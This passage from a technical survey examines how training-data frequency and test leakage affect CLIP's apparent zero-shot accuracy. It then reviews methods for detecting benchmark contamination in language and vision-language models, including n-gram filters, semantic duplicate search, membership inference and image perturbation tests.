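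In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) asked how often a concept appears in a corpus, rather than whether it appears at all. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets. For classification, the concepts are the class names. For tests of matching images with captions or generating images from prompts, they are the nouns in the text, such as "man" and "hat" in "A man is wearing a hat". The study covers 34 models (10 versions of CLIP and 24 image generators) and five public corpora with between 3 million and about 400 million image-text pairs. It could not include OpenAI's own corpus, which is not public.

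To count a concept in captions, a program reduces words to their dictionary forms and records which captions contain each one. A caption matches "letter opener" if it contains both "letter" and "opener". To count the concept in images, a tagging network called RAM++ compares each image with a written description of the concept and estimates the probability that the concept is present. The researchers accepted only tags with a probability of at least 0.7. An image-caption pair adds to the concept's frequency only if both the image and the caption match.

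Requiring a concept to appear in both the image and the caption matters because captions are unreliable. In LAION-400M, the largest of the corpora, the image and caption shared no concept in 5.3% of pairs. In YFCC-15M, which consists of Flickr photographs, the figure was 36.5%. When the researchers checked 200 pairs from each corpus by hand, they found similar rates of 7% and 40.5%.

### Accuracy and concept frequency

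Accuracy rose with frequency in every corpus and for every type of model, roughly along a straight line when frequency is on a logarithmic scale:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(frequency)

Here b is the number of percentage points gained for each tenfold increase in a concept's frequency. The table below gives CLIP's average accuracy (%) for concepts in each frequency range. ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-L/14 are image encoder designs.

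| Corpus and encoder | 0 | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M, ResNet-50 | 5.1 | 13.9 | 20.2 | 32.9 | 44.3 |
| CC-12M, ViT-B/16 | 16.5 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 |
| YFCC-15M, ViT-B/16 | 20.8 | 25.1 | 29.7 | 38.7 | 46.0 |
| LAION-400M, ViT-B/16 | 51.8 | 52.1 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 70.7 |
| LAION-400M, ViT-L/14 | 60.4 | 58.9 | 62.4 | 67.6 | 76.7 |

The accuracy of the ViT-B/16 model trained on LAION-400M rises by 18.6 points between the second column of the table and the last. That range covers three tenfold increases in the number of examples, so the average gain is 6.2 points per increase. At that rate, a concept with 50 examples needs 450 more to gain 6.2 points, then 4,500 more for the next 6.2 and 45,000 more for the 6.2 after that. A gain of 20 points would take about 1,700 times as many examples. This is the "exponential data" in the title. The trend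 is only approximate, since the three gains in the table are 5.0, 4.2 and 9.4 points.

Needing so much data is a problem because over two-thirds of the concepts in each corpus have almost negligible frequencies. Selecting different web pages doesn't help much, since concepts that are rare in one corpus tend to be rare in the others. Concept frequencies have correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 between corpora.

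In two of the smaller corpora, accuracy dips slightly for the most common concepts. Udandarao and colleagues suggest this is because many of them are ambiguous words, such as "watch", "bear" and "fly", or broad categories such as "dog".

The researchers tested whether accuracy rises with concept frequency only because common concepts have more near-copies of the test pictures in the corpus. They used a model trained on a 200-million-image version of LAION after the 50 million images most similar to test pictures had been removed. The model's accuracy fell considerably overall, but still rose with frequency in the same way. The trend also appeared in a model trained on 30 million synthetic pairs, in models with modified training objectives, and when the researchers counted only captions or only images.

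For image generators, the evidence is weaker. The main measure is an automatic score of how attractive the images look, and human ratings from an earlier study followed the trend inconsistently. The researchers therefore asked six volunteers to judge Stable Diffusion's portraits of public figures, and those mentioned more often in the training captions were more recognisable. Frequency almost has to matter here, because a person's appearance can't be inferred from an unfamiliar name.

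### Whether the correlation rules out generalisation

Udandarao and colleagues conclude that CLIP's performance is not zero-shot generalisation. In the older sense of the term, any exposure to the concept is enough to justify that conclusion. The sloping line is evidence of how many examples the models need. A learner that generalises well would still improve with more examples, so the slope doesn't show that CLIP fails to generalise. Recognising a new photograph of a familiar concept is also generalisation, though it is less impressive than recognising a new concept.

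Rare concepts may also be harder to recognize. They include many birds and aircraft that only specialists can tell apart, such as the prairie warbler or the Airbus A310, and a model might confuse these even if it had thousands of pictures of each. Since the same concepts are rare in every web corpus, comparing corpora does little to separate the effect of rarity from that of difficulty. The synthetic corpus is a better control to the extent that it makes different concepts common. The most direct test would be to train several models on the same corpus, changing only the number of examples of one concept. The correlation is convincing evidence of where CLIP will do badly, but weaker evidence of how much extra examples would help.

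Concepts with a count of zero may not directly test zero-shot ability in the older sense. With the small corpora, accuracy on these concepts is much lower than on concepts with even a few examples, which fits the conclusion of Udandarao and colleagues well. The gap disappears with LAION-400M, where the ViT-L/14 model scored 60.4% on concepts with no match and 58.9% on those with one to ten.

Either the larger models can recognise concepts they have never seen, or the concepts were in the corpus and the program missed them. The second explanation is quite likely for many concepts, because the strict threshold for image tags causes the program to miss examples. The researchers left concepts with a count of zero out of their main analysis for this reason. If the program finds no examples of a concept in a corpus of 400 million pairs, there could still be many, whereas a corpus of 3 million may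 well have none.

### "Let It Wag!"

Udandarao and colleagues also built a test called "Let It Wag!", which has 130,000 pictures of 290 concepts that are among the least frequent in LAION-400M, where their median count is 97.5. To reduce overlap with existing corpora, they collected only pictures from after January 2023.

All 40 CLIP-type models tested scored lower on "Let It Wag!" than on ImageNet. The paper's text gives the difference as up to 20 points, but its full results show gaps of about 12 to 37 points. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored 75.5% on ImageNet and 45.3% on "Let It Wag!". ImageNet scores also didn't reflect better models' advantage on rare concepts. Two models tied at 83.4% on ImageNet but scored 67.3% and 71.9% on "Let It Wag!".

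The comparison with ImageNet doesn't isolate the effect of rarity, because "Let It Wag!" also contains many species and aircraft models that look alike. It still shows that a high ImageNet score is a poor predictor of how well a model recognises less common things, which is what many people would want a zero-shot model for.

### Copies of test images

A concept can be common in a corpus that contains none of the test images, so copied images need a separate check. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, searched seven widely used datasets for copies by comparing the images' CLIP embeddings by cosine similarity. They counted two images as identical if their similarity was at least 0.98 and as nearly identical if it was between 0.95 and 0.98. Nearly identical images often showed the same person or object in a slightly different pose.

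Every test set the researchers examined had some pictures in LAION-400M. Counting both kinds of match, the share was 10.7% for OpenImages, 4.6% each for ImageNet and the captioning dataset COCO, and 1.8% for Flickr30k, another collection of captioned photographs. The true rates are probably higher, because in a test on pictures the researchers had cropped, rotated or recoloured, their method caught only 16% at the lower threshold.

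They then took a version of CLIP trained on LAION-400M and compared its zero-shot accuracy on leaked and other ImageNet pictures. It scored 67.7% on 2,281 leaked pictures and 53.5% on the rest. Leaked pictures are 4.6% of the test, so their effect on the total is

0.046 × (67.7 − 53.5) ≈ 0.65 points

The leaked pictures may also be easier for other reasons, since pictures that spread across the web tend to be clear and typical. The model scored 60.2% on the 271 identical pictures, which is lower than its score on the larger leaked group. If memorised copies were the main cause of the higher scores, we would expect it to score higher on the identical pictures, though 271 pictures are too few for a precise comparison.

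Evidence of memorisation is stronger for ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels. ImageNet's training and validation sets share some pictures, and 98.6% of the identical ones have a different label in each set. ResNet-50 was right on 29% of the validation pictures with conflicting labels and all 11 of those with matching labels, compared with 80% overall. If the shared pictures were simply easy to classify, it would have done well on both groups.

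Copied images seem to add little to CLIP's overall ImageNet score. They could still matter when two models score less than a point apart, particularly if their corpora contain different numbers of copies.

### Removing the most similar images

Training images that are not copies of a test image can still closely resemble it. This is a particular concern for robustness tests such as ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of ImageNet's classes, and ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions of them. Both are meant to differ from ImageNet's photographs, but the pretraining dataset LAION contains many drawings.

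In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023), CLIP was right on 69% of the sketches with a copy in LAION and on 35% of those with no close counterpart. To find out how far such similarity explains the scores, the researchers removed the closest images and trained CLIP again. For each test picture t, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and used that similarity as a limit:

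limit(t) = the largest s(t, z) for any z in ImageNet's training set

They then deleted every LAION image x whose similarity s(t, x) to any test picture t was above the limit for that picture. For example, if the closest ImageNet picture to a sketch of a dog has a similarity of 0.6, every LAION image with a similarity above 0.6 to that sketch is deleted. The remaining LAION images are no closer to the test pictures than ImageNet's are.

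Applying this to ImageNet-Sketch removed 8.3 million of about 200 million images, and CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. When the same was done for ImageNet-R, accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. Doing it for six tests at once removed 12.4 million images and changed scores on the four tests of photographs by at most slightly more than one point.

A model trained only on ImageNet that matched CLIP's accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP still scored over 44% when its training corpus was no more similar to the test set than ImageNet is. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that very similar images are not the main reason for CLIP's success. But they noted that they had removed only the drawings close to the test images and left many others. CLIP might, for example, have learned what dogs look like from photographs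 and how drawings depict animals from sketches of cats.

### Training only on photographs

A year later, an overlapping team removed drawings in general. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), they labelled 19,000 LAION images and 12,000 test images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural images have fine textures, as photographs do, while renditions have flat or simplified ones. They trained classifiers on these labels and used them to sort the rest of the corpus, keeping only images classified with very high confidence. This produced collections of 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions.

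They also sorted the corpus from the 2023 experiment. At least 6.4% of its 187 million images, or almost 12 million, were still renditions.

The researchers then trained CLIP on several corpora of 57 million image-text pairs. They had also removed pictures of the wrong kind from the tests, since some collections of paintings or clip art contained photographs. The table gives average percentage accuracy on the cleaned tests.

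| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on renditions was less than half as high, while accuracy on natural images was slightly better. The two mixed corpora are the most useful comparison because they differ from the first corpus only in having renditions in place of some natural images, whereas the random sample also has many ambiguous images.

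Some ability carried over from photographs, since 17.8% is far better than guessing among hundreds of classes. Models that had trained on more natural images also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on drawings.

### New combinations of class and style

The two experiments are consistent if CLIP's training data must include both the style of a test and its classes, but not necessarily in the same image. In the 2023 experiment, the training data lacked the closest matches to the test drawings but still contained millions of other drawings. In the 2024 experiment, it contained no clear examples of the style. The controlled experiments by Kempf and colleagues support this explanation.

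Kempf and colleagues trained small CLIP models on photographs of all the test classes and different selections of other styles, then tested them on sketches. The models chose from a fixed list of class names, and the test sketches came from only some of those classes. In the table below, the "other styles" are clip art, infographics, paintings and very simple doodles.

| Training images besides photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
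|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other classes on the list | 19.2% |
| Sketches of classes not on the list | 27.1% |
| Other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of other classes on the list | 28.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of classes not on the list | 36.9% |
| Other styles, and sketches of all classes on the list | 44.3% |

The best model trained without sketches of any tested class reached 36.9% accuracy, closing 70% of the gap between the model trained only on photographs and the one trained on sketches of every class. Much of CLIP's accuracy on drawings can therefore come from combining a familiar class with a familiar style. The rest seems to require training on pictures of that class in that style.

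Training on sketches of other classes on the list of possible answers slightly lowered accuracy. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut. If all the sketches in training show cats, cars or chairs, the model may treat a sketchy look as evidence for one of those classes and misclassify a sketch of a dog. Replacing them with sketches of things that were not possible answers removed this shortcut and raised accuracy by about 8 points. The models that Xian and colleagues tested had a similar weakness, labelling new animals as familiar ones.

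Kempf and colleagues think this kind of combination could also explain why CLIP did so well in the 2023 experiment, though they call for further analysis. The two experiments don't match exactly, because the 2023 method deleted only images above a similarity threshold and may have left some less similar drawings of the tested classes in the corpus. CLIP may have combined classes and styles, learned from the remaining drawings, or done both.

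A model can also fail to combine a class and a style that it has seen only separately. A model trained on doodles of some classes recognised 50.7% of new doodles of those classes but only 1.7% of doodles of the others. Inside the network, doodles shared fewer intermediate features with the other styles. The model seems to have learned to recognise doodles without connecting them to what it had learned from photographs. Rewriting the captions to remove mentions of style brought the final embeddings closer together but did not improve the result.

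The retraining experiments used small versions of CLIP, trained on at most about 200 million image-text pairs. In the 2024 study, the model trained on natural images did about 40% as well on most tests of renditions as one trained on a random sample of the same size. This was true whether the corpus had 4 million pairs or 57 million, which gives some reason to expect that larger models depend on style in the same way. Larger web corpora are likely to cover more styles, so fewer tests will reveal this dependence.

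## Checking whether a task was in the training data

A search of a training corpus can show that a test question and its answer were in it, but a search that finds nothing may have missed a paraphrase, a translation or a copy in a file it didn't cover. Showing that a task is unseen is therefore much harder than showing that it was seen, and it requires an estimate of how often the search misses a real match.

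Researchers can estimate a model's exposure to a task when its training data is open. Otherwise, they have to infer exposure from dates or from the model's behaviour, and they can overestimate or underestimate it.

### Matching the wording

The usual check looks for n-gram overlap, a run of n tokens that a test item shares with the training data. The result depends on the choice of n. For example, the ferry question from earlier has 15 words: "A ferry leaves at 14:50 and the crossing takes 95 minutes. When does it arrive?" If n is 13 words, replacing "crossing" with "trip" prevents a match. If n is 5, the question matches any other that ends "minutes. When does it arrive?"

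Developers use different match lengths when they check for overlap between training and test data, so their overlap figures are hard to compare. OpenAI used 13-grams for GPT-3 and runs of 50 characters for GPT-4, Meta used 8 tokens for Llama 3, and Anthropic used 20 tokens for Claude Opus 4.5.

Someone also has to read the matches to establish what kind of exposure, if any, each one shows. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) lists text that well-known benchmarks share with The Pile, a public training corpus. Some of it comes from actual questions, including an MMLU question about normal subgroups. Other matches are the alphabet, the name of a Nikon lens and sentences from news stories. One is a stock phrase from law-school admission tests, "could be a complete and accurate list of the", which suggests that the corpus contains questions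 of that type but not that it contains the test item.

Scanning trillions of tokens for every question is slow, so some tools index the whole corpus first. Infini-gram, a public search engine, uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in the alphabetical order of the text that starts there. This order puts all copies of a phrase next to each other, and a program can find them by repeatedly halving the range it searches. For a corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens, 43 halvings are enough, because 2⁴³ is about 8.8 trillion. An index removes the uncertainty of searching only a sample, but it still finds only exact wording.

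Spiesberger and colleagues measured how much such methods miss. They applied the filters that developers describe in their model releases to the semantic duplicates already confirmed in Olmo 3's training data. The table gives the percentage of duplicates each filter would have removed.

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| 50-character match (GPT-4) | 6.52 | 0.27 |
| 13-gram overlap (GPT-3) | 6.09 | 0.10 |
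| Full filter for Olmo 3 | 5.83 | 0.10 |
| Full filter for Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| All methods tested, together | 10.87 | 0.57 |

No single method removed more than about 6.5%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the filters, because the Olmo team had already cleaned this corpus and may have removed the duplicates that are easiest to catch, and because many of the remaining pairs share an algorithm but little text. Even so, when an n-gram filter finds nothing, that is almost no evidence that a corpus lacks semantic duplicates.

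### Passages that a model completes without a match

An n-gram check can miss text even when a model can reproduce it word for word. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then looked for 50-token passages where a model, given the first half, reproduced the second half exactly. Their model with 1.6 billion parameters completed about 152,000 passages this way.

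The researchers deleted every exact copy of the passages from the training data and trained new models, which still completed up to 40% of the passages. When they instead deleted any stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a passage, the models completed about 1%.

A search of the original data for text similar to a few randomly chosen surviving passages found near-copies every time. The passages that survived the strictest filter were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. A model that completes a long and unusual passage has therefore probably trained on it or on near-copies, but an n-gram search may find neither.

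Liu and colleagues also produced this effect on purpose. They took recent texts of about 1,000 characters and made up to 2,000 garbled versions of each. In one experiment, they replaced about half the tokens with random ones. After fine-tuning on the garbled versions, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could reproduce the original. A dishonest developer could use the same method to train on a benchmark and still report no n-gram overlap.

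### Searching by meaning

Spiesberger and colleagues looked for reworded test items by comparing embeddings and having a language model check whether the closest matches were duplicates. The model's check is necessary because no similarity threshold separates duplicates from other texts. Below a cosine similarity of about 0.35, fewer than 1% of the pairs they checked were duplicates. Above 0.8, 60% to 85% were, so many of the most similar texts still posed a different problem.

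Both stages miss some duplicates. The judge checked at most 100 texts per test item in each dataset, so it missed any duplicates ranked lower. It recognised at least 96% of the pairs that the researchers had labelled as the same task. Where the training problem was the more general one, it missed 30.4% of pairs in CodeForces and 16.5% in MBPP. The CodeForces figure comes from only 23 hand-labelled problems, so the true rate could easily be 15% or 50%.

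This kind of search also takes a lot of computation. Embedding 260 GB of text took about two days on eight H100 processors, and the researchers did not have the resources to embed the whole pretraining corpus. To reduce the computation, they trained a smaller model on the judge's labels. In a trial on CodeForces pairs, the smaller model found 107 of 128 duplicates and wrongly flagged 3 of 384 other texts.

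A classifier with these error rates could not replace the whole procedure, because duplicates are rare. If 4 in every 10,000 texts are duplicates, it would find about 3 of them and wrongly flag about 78 other texts. There would probably be fewer false alarms in practice, since most of a corpus looks much less like the test items than the texts in the trial did. A first stage that discards unrelated text is still useful.

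### What an empty sample can rule out

Suppose that a tester searches a random 1% of a corpus for duplicates of a test question and finds none. If the corpus contains D duplicates, each has a 99% chance of being outside the sample. The probability that the sample misses all of them is

P(none found) = 0.99ᴰ

If the corpus contains D = 299 duplicates, the probability of an empty result is about 0.0495, just under 5%. An empty result therefore lets the tester exclude 299 or more duplicates at 95% confidence. It doesn't rule out 200 duplicates, because a corpus with that many would still give an empty result about 13% of the time.

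If the judge also misses 30.4% of the duplicates in the sample, the chance of finding any given duplicate falls to 0.01 × 0.696 = 0.00696. The condition becomes

(1 − 0.00696)ᴰ < 0.05

and the smallest D that satisfies it is 429. The same calculation for larger samples gives the following results.

| Share of corpus searched | Duplicates excluded if the judge misses none | Duplicates excluded if the judge misses 30.4% |
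|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 or more | 429 or more |
| 10% | 29 or more | 42 or more |
| 50% | 5 or more | 8 or more |
| 100% | 1 or more | 3 or more |

If a tester searches the whole corpus with this judge and finds no duplicates, the corpus could still contain two, because the judge would miss both about 9% of the time.

The calculation assumes that duplicates enter the sample independently and that the judge's errors are independent, but neither is quite true. If every web page with the question has ten versions of it, the sample picks up all ten or none, and an empty result rules out 299 such pages, or 2,990 duplicates. Correlated errors by the judge are worse because a larger sample doesn't help. If all the duplicates are copies of one rewording that the judge fails to recognise, it will miss every copy in the sample.

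These limits apply to the 250 MuSR murder mysteries. Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates of them in a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data. Assuming they would have recognised any duplicate in the sample, this rules out a total of 299 or more duplicates of the mysteries in the full pretraining data. It doesn't rule out 200 copies of a single mystery, and Allen-Zhu and Li's models could store a good deal about facts that appeared 100 times in training.

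### A full search for little-known documents

In *Critical Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025) tried to show that a whole archive was absent from a model's training data. They were testing whether language models can suggest plausible events to fill gaps in the recorded lives of obscure people, and the test would fail if the models had been trained on the records. The archive is a digital collection of 20,686 documents of Black writing and thought from the early 1700s onwards. Much of it had appeared in print, but a sizeable part had never circulated widely. They used OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, because its training data are public.

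One study split each document in a collection into sentences and searched the entire training set for every sentence. A document scored one point each time one of its sentences appeared in a training document, and it was labelled "seen" if it reached 100 points. The study excluded the 4,499 "seen" documents, just over a fifth of the collection.

A fixed threshold of 100 can mislabel documents because of their length. A 40-sentence letter that appears in full in two training documents scores only 80, so it counts as unseen. A long trial transcript could reach 100 from stock sentences such as "I don't know." The seen documents averaged about 6,700 tokens and the unseen ones about 1,900, which suggests that length influenced the labels, although long published works may also be more common on the web.

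To check the labels, Sui and colleagues gave OLMo 2 the first 20 sentences of 500 seen and 500 unseen documents and compared its continuations with the real ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.3009 for seen documents and 0.2782 for unseen ones. The gap was largest just after the supplied text and then shrank, as it would if the model remembered some of the seen documents. But a gap this small could also mean that the seen documents were slightly more conventional and so easier to continue.

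Removing documents was not enough, because the model could have learned about the same people elsewhere. So the researchers collected rare names from the remaining documents and searched the training set for those as well. They kept 322 names with fewer than 100 matches, then manually removed people the documents mention only in passing, which left 156.

This search is unusually thorough, and it makes it unlikely that OLMo 2 was trained on much text about most of these people. It doesn't show that they were absent from the training data, because "unseen" here allows up to 99 exact matches, and the search would have missed a retelling of the same events that used other words and left out the name.

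### Release dates and stated cutoffs

When a model's training data is not public, the simplest evidence that a test was not in it is that the test is newer than the final version of the weights. This is easy to establish if the weights can be downloaded. If a company offers the model only as an online service, outsiders depend on the company to say whether the model has changed.

Comparing a model's results on older and newer problems can reveal that its score is misleading. Zhang and colleagues recount that OpenAI reported strong results for GPT-4 on CodeForces problems and said there was no contamination. An outside check then found that the model solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. Even if the newer problems were harder, that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

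A stated knowledge cutoff is weaker evidence than a release date. Outsiders can't verify it, and it may cover only the pretraining corpus, with later material used in post-training. Companies may also train later models on questions that testers submit to their online services, as Li and Flanigan suspect OpenAI did with the FOMC dataset.

Even if a test is newer than a model's training data, that data may contain older semantic duplicates of the test items or examples of the same type of task. The protection is also temporary, because developers train new models on more recent data, which may include the test.

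### Counting failed questions as unseen

Some testers try to strengthen a date cutoff by removing every question that a model can answer, on the theory that a right answer may reflect earlier exposure. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this for OLMo 2 in *LUMOS*. They collected multiple-choice questions about events after 25 March 2025, when the model was already complete. They asked each question without its options, 11 times for each of three model sizes, and discarded it if any of the models answered correctly even once. The table compares per cent accuracy on the multiple-choice questions with and without this filter.

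| Model size | Current events, date only | Current events, date and filter | RealTime QA, date only | RealTime QA, date and filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 47.5 | 32.9 | 24.6 | 33.9 |
| 13B | 52.6 | 36.4 | 32.0 | 38.2 |
| 32B | 60.5 | 43.8 | 41.8 | 43.6 |

On current events, the filter lowered accuracy by about 15 to 17 points. The filter biases this result. Suppose a model has seen none of 100 questions but can work out 30 of them from older knowledge, for example by inferring that the person who led a country in 2024 still led it during a 2025 summit. The filter deletes those 30 questions and keeps the 70 that the model got wrong, so much of the model's poor performance on unseen questions comes from the selection.

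Ye and colleagues acknowledge the bias and report both filtered and unfiltered results, but their main analysis uses the filtered ones. This choice affects their conclusions. Their claim that even the largest model stays below 50% accuracy on unseen content is true for the filtered questions but not for the unfiltered questions on current events. The filter also widens the largest model's accuracy gap between seen web questions and unseen current events from 20 points to 36.

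On RealTime QA, a set of news questions, scores were instead 2 to 9 points higher with the filter. Removing questions that the models could answer should not raise scores, so the two versions may differ in some other way. The 20-point gap on current events is still large, and it is a better estimate of the difference between seen and unseen material because the choice of questions did not depend on the models' answers.

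### Membership inference

Membership inference uses a model's outputs to estimate whether a particular example was in its training data. Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they have trained on, so the simplest methods flag an example if its overall probability is unusually high. Others look only at the least likely words, because unseen text is more likely to contain a few words with very low probabilities. Both approaches need a threshold, which testers usually set using examples known to be inside or outside the training data.

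Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models*, show how those examples can mislead. A standard test set for these methods has 300 training pictures from COCO, collected from Flickr before 2014, and 300 Flickr pictures from after 2024. The researchers trained a small image classifier, with no access to any vision-language model, on half of the pictures and tested it on the other half. Its AUC was 99.1%, meaning that it correctly ranks a random pair of pictures, one from each group, 99.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

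The best real membership method reached 66.6% on LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model. The small classifier had learned to tell old pictures from new ones and can't have detected what LLaVA had trained on. The membership methods may have been picking up the same differences. To test this, Zhu and colleagues built a set of pictures that were all in the training data but came from two different sources. Some methods still separated the two sources as if only one had been in the training data, with an AUC of up to 90.9%. When the researchers instead split pictures from the same source at random, the methods did only slightly better than guessing.

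A tester who uses recent pictures as examples of unseen data may therefore conclude that a model was trained on a benchmark when the benchmark is only older than those pictures. False positives are a problem even without this bias. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of new pictures, the best method for LLaVA-1.5 caught 21.7% of the training pictures in the Flickr set. If 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 pictures had been in training, the method would correctly flag about 22 of them and wrongly flag 45 of the other 900, so about two-thirds of the flagged pictures would be false positives.

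Zhu and colleagues attribute the difficulty partly to scale, since a model trained only once on each of many millions of pictures retains little trace of any of them. They found that membership inference becomes feasible when the model was trained for several passes over a small dataset, when the tester has a picture's original text, or when the tester combines evidence from many pictures. Combining evidence suits benchmarks because testers usually want to know about the whole set.

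### Tests of order and recall

Oren and colleagues proposed a test in 2023 that pools evidence in this way, using the order of a benchmark's items. If the order in the published file is arbitrary, a model that has never trained on the file should be no more likely to give the highest probability to that order than to any other. The tester computes the model's probability for the published order and for, say, 99 random ones. Without exposure, the published order has a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first.

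Unlike most membership inference methods, this test has a known false positive rate, provided that the order of the items is arbitrary and doesn't, for example, run from easy to hard. However, it detects contamination only if the model trained on the items in their published order often enough to memorize that order. It would miss a shuffled copy, a single leaked question or a set of paraphrases.

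Other tests check recall directly. A tester can give the model a dataset's name and the beginning of an item, then see whether it completes the item. Some benchmark creators also include a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that helps developers filter the files out of training data. If a model can produce the string, it has probably trained on text that contained it. But that text may only have discussed the string, and copies of test items often circulate without it. Zhang and colleagues add that a developer could train a model not to reveal its training data, which would defeat all of these tests.

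### Changing the picture and the answer

Another approach is to alter the test items and see whether the model can still solve them. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) did this with images in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*. In one example, the model must give the speed limit on a road. An image generator redraws the scene with a different number on the sign, so the question stays the same but the correct answer changes. A model that can read the sign should get both versions right, while one that has memorised the original will tend to give the old answer.

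The researchers deliberately trained two open models on benchmarks and compared them with the clean originals. They removed items whose questions no longer had a clear answer after they altered the picture, which left 440 of the 765 in RealWorldQA and about a third of the 1,500 in MMStar. The table gives percentage accuracy on MMStar.

| Model | Passes through the test data | Original items | Altered items | Change in points |
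|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0 | 37.8 | 69.3 | +31.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 1 | 52.5 | 44.2 | −8.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 3 | 54.3 | 38.2 | −16.2 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 0 | 62.0 | 78.2 | +16.2 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 1 | 78.4 | 71.3 | −7.1 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 3 | 96.0 | 63.6 | −32.3 |

The clean models improved because the altered pictures were easier, often with the important detail larger and clearer. All the contaminated models got worse, and more training on the test data produced a larger drop. The method also detected models trained on paraphrased questions, though one trained for a single pass dropped by only about a point. Existing tests did less well, and Park and colleagues report that Oren and colleagues' method failed on these models, although they describe it as testing the order of answer options rather than the order of items.

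The evidence is much weaker for exposure during pretraining. To imitate it, the researchers mixed RealWorldQA into 665,000 other training examples and trained LLaVA on the mixture for one pass. The contaminated model scored 51.8% on the original items and 50.0% on the altered ones, while the clean model scored 52.1% and 56.4%. The drop that marked the first model as contaminated amounts to 8 questions out of 440. The leak also hadn't raised that model's score on the original items, and a web-scale corpus would dilute the benchmark far more than this mixture did.

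The method's false positive rate is also uncertain, because the researchers had only a few clean models to test. The method relies on the altered items being no harder than the originals. If they were harder, a clean model would also do worse on them, and the tester would wrongly flag it. The method could entirely miss practice at the task type, since a model that had learned a general way of answering such questions should do well on both versions.

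### Should developers report the overlap?

Only the developer of a closed model can search its training data. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that any developer who publishes scores on a public test should also publish either the training data or figures for how much of the test that data contains. They compare this to expecting statisticians to report confidence intervals with their estimates. Of the 30 models they examined in 2024, nine met a minimum standard. Four had open training data, and the developers of the other five had published an overlap analysis or described how they filtered out test items. Google had published an analysis for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but it gave too little detail about the method to qualify.

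Such reports are still needed even though testers can keep their questions private or write new ones. Private questions require the public to trust whoever holds them, and new questions can soon end up in training data. Developers also continue to report scores on public benchmarks, and readers need some way to interpret those scores.

Another objection is that the figures would not be comparable, because developers use different values of n and, with several stages of training, it isn't obvious which data to count. Zhang and colleagues tried to organise a common protocol with shared benchmarks and scripts. Meta, Cohere and Writer showed interest, but most developers had little incentive to join.

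A more serious risk is that low overlap figures will falsely reassure readers. A developer could honestly report almost no n-gram overlap for a benchmark even if every item has semantic duplicates in the corpus, as every MBPP item does in Olmo 3's. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend that developers report other measures as well. Overlap figures are still useful if readers treat them as a minimum estimate of contamination, because a high figure is a reason to doubt a score.

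Developers mostly disclose how they cleaned their data, not how much overlap remained. Spiesberger and colleagues (2026) reviewed the filters that seven developers had described, in releases as recent as Claude Opus 4.5 and Olmo 3 from late 2025. Every method that a developer named compares wording, and the reported n-grams range from 10 to 20 tokens. Google mentions a semantic filter for Gemini 2.5 but gives no details. The documentation for newer releases either omits filtering or cites older documents, and OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra doesn't identify individual benchmarks.

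Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that researchers build a small, openly available model for recognising semantic duplicates, and that developers report how many it finds. Using the same tool on their private data would make developers' figures easier to compare, but outsiders would still have to trust them to run it on all that data.

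## Tasks and models designed to rule out prior exposure

A corpus search rarely settles whether a task is new to a model, so some researchers try to make prior exposure impossible, or at least unlikely. They train a model only on text older than the task, set the task in a very rare or newly invented language, or choose a problem that nobody has solved.

Each of these methods removes some kinds of exposure and leaves others. The table shows what each would exclude if it worked as intended.

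| Method | What it excludes | What it leaves in the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| A Python test for a model trained on text from before 1931 | The test items, rewordings of them, all computer programming | English, arithmetic, the alphabet, letter-shift ciphers |
| Ordinary programming problems in an obscure language | Large amounts of practice in that language | The same problems solved in common languages, and some code in the obscure one |
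| Sentences in a language invented for the test | Any text in that language | The grammar of real languages, and practice at following written rules |
| An unsolved mathematical problem | A published solution | The question, partial results and methods of proof |

### A model trained on text from before 1931

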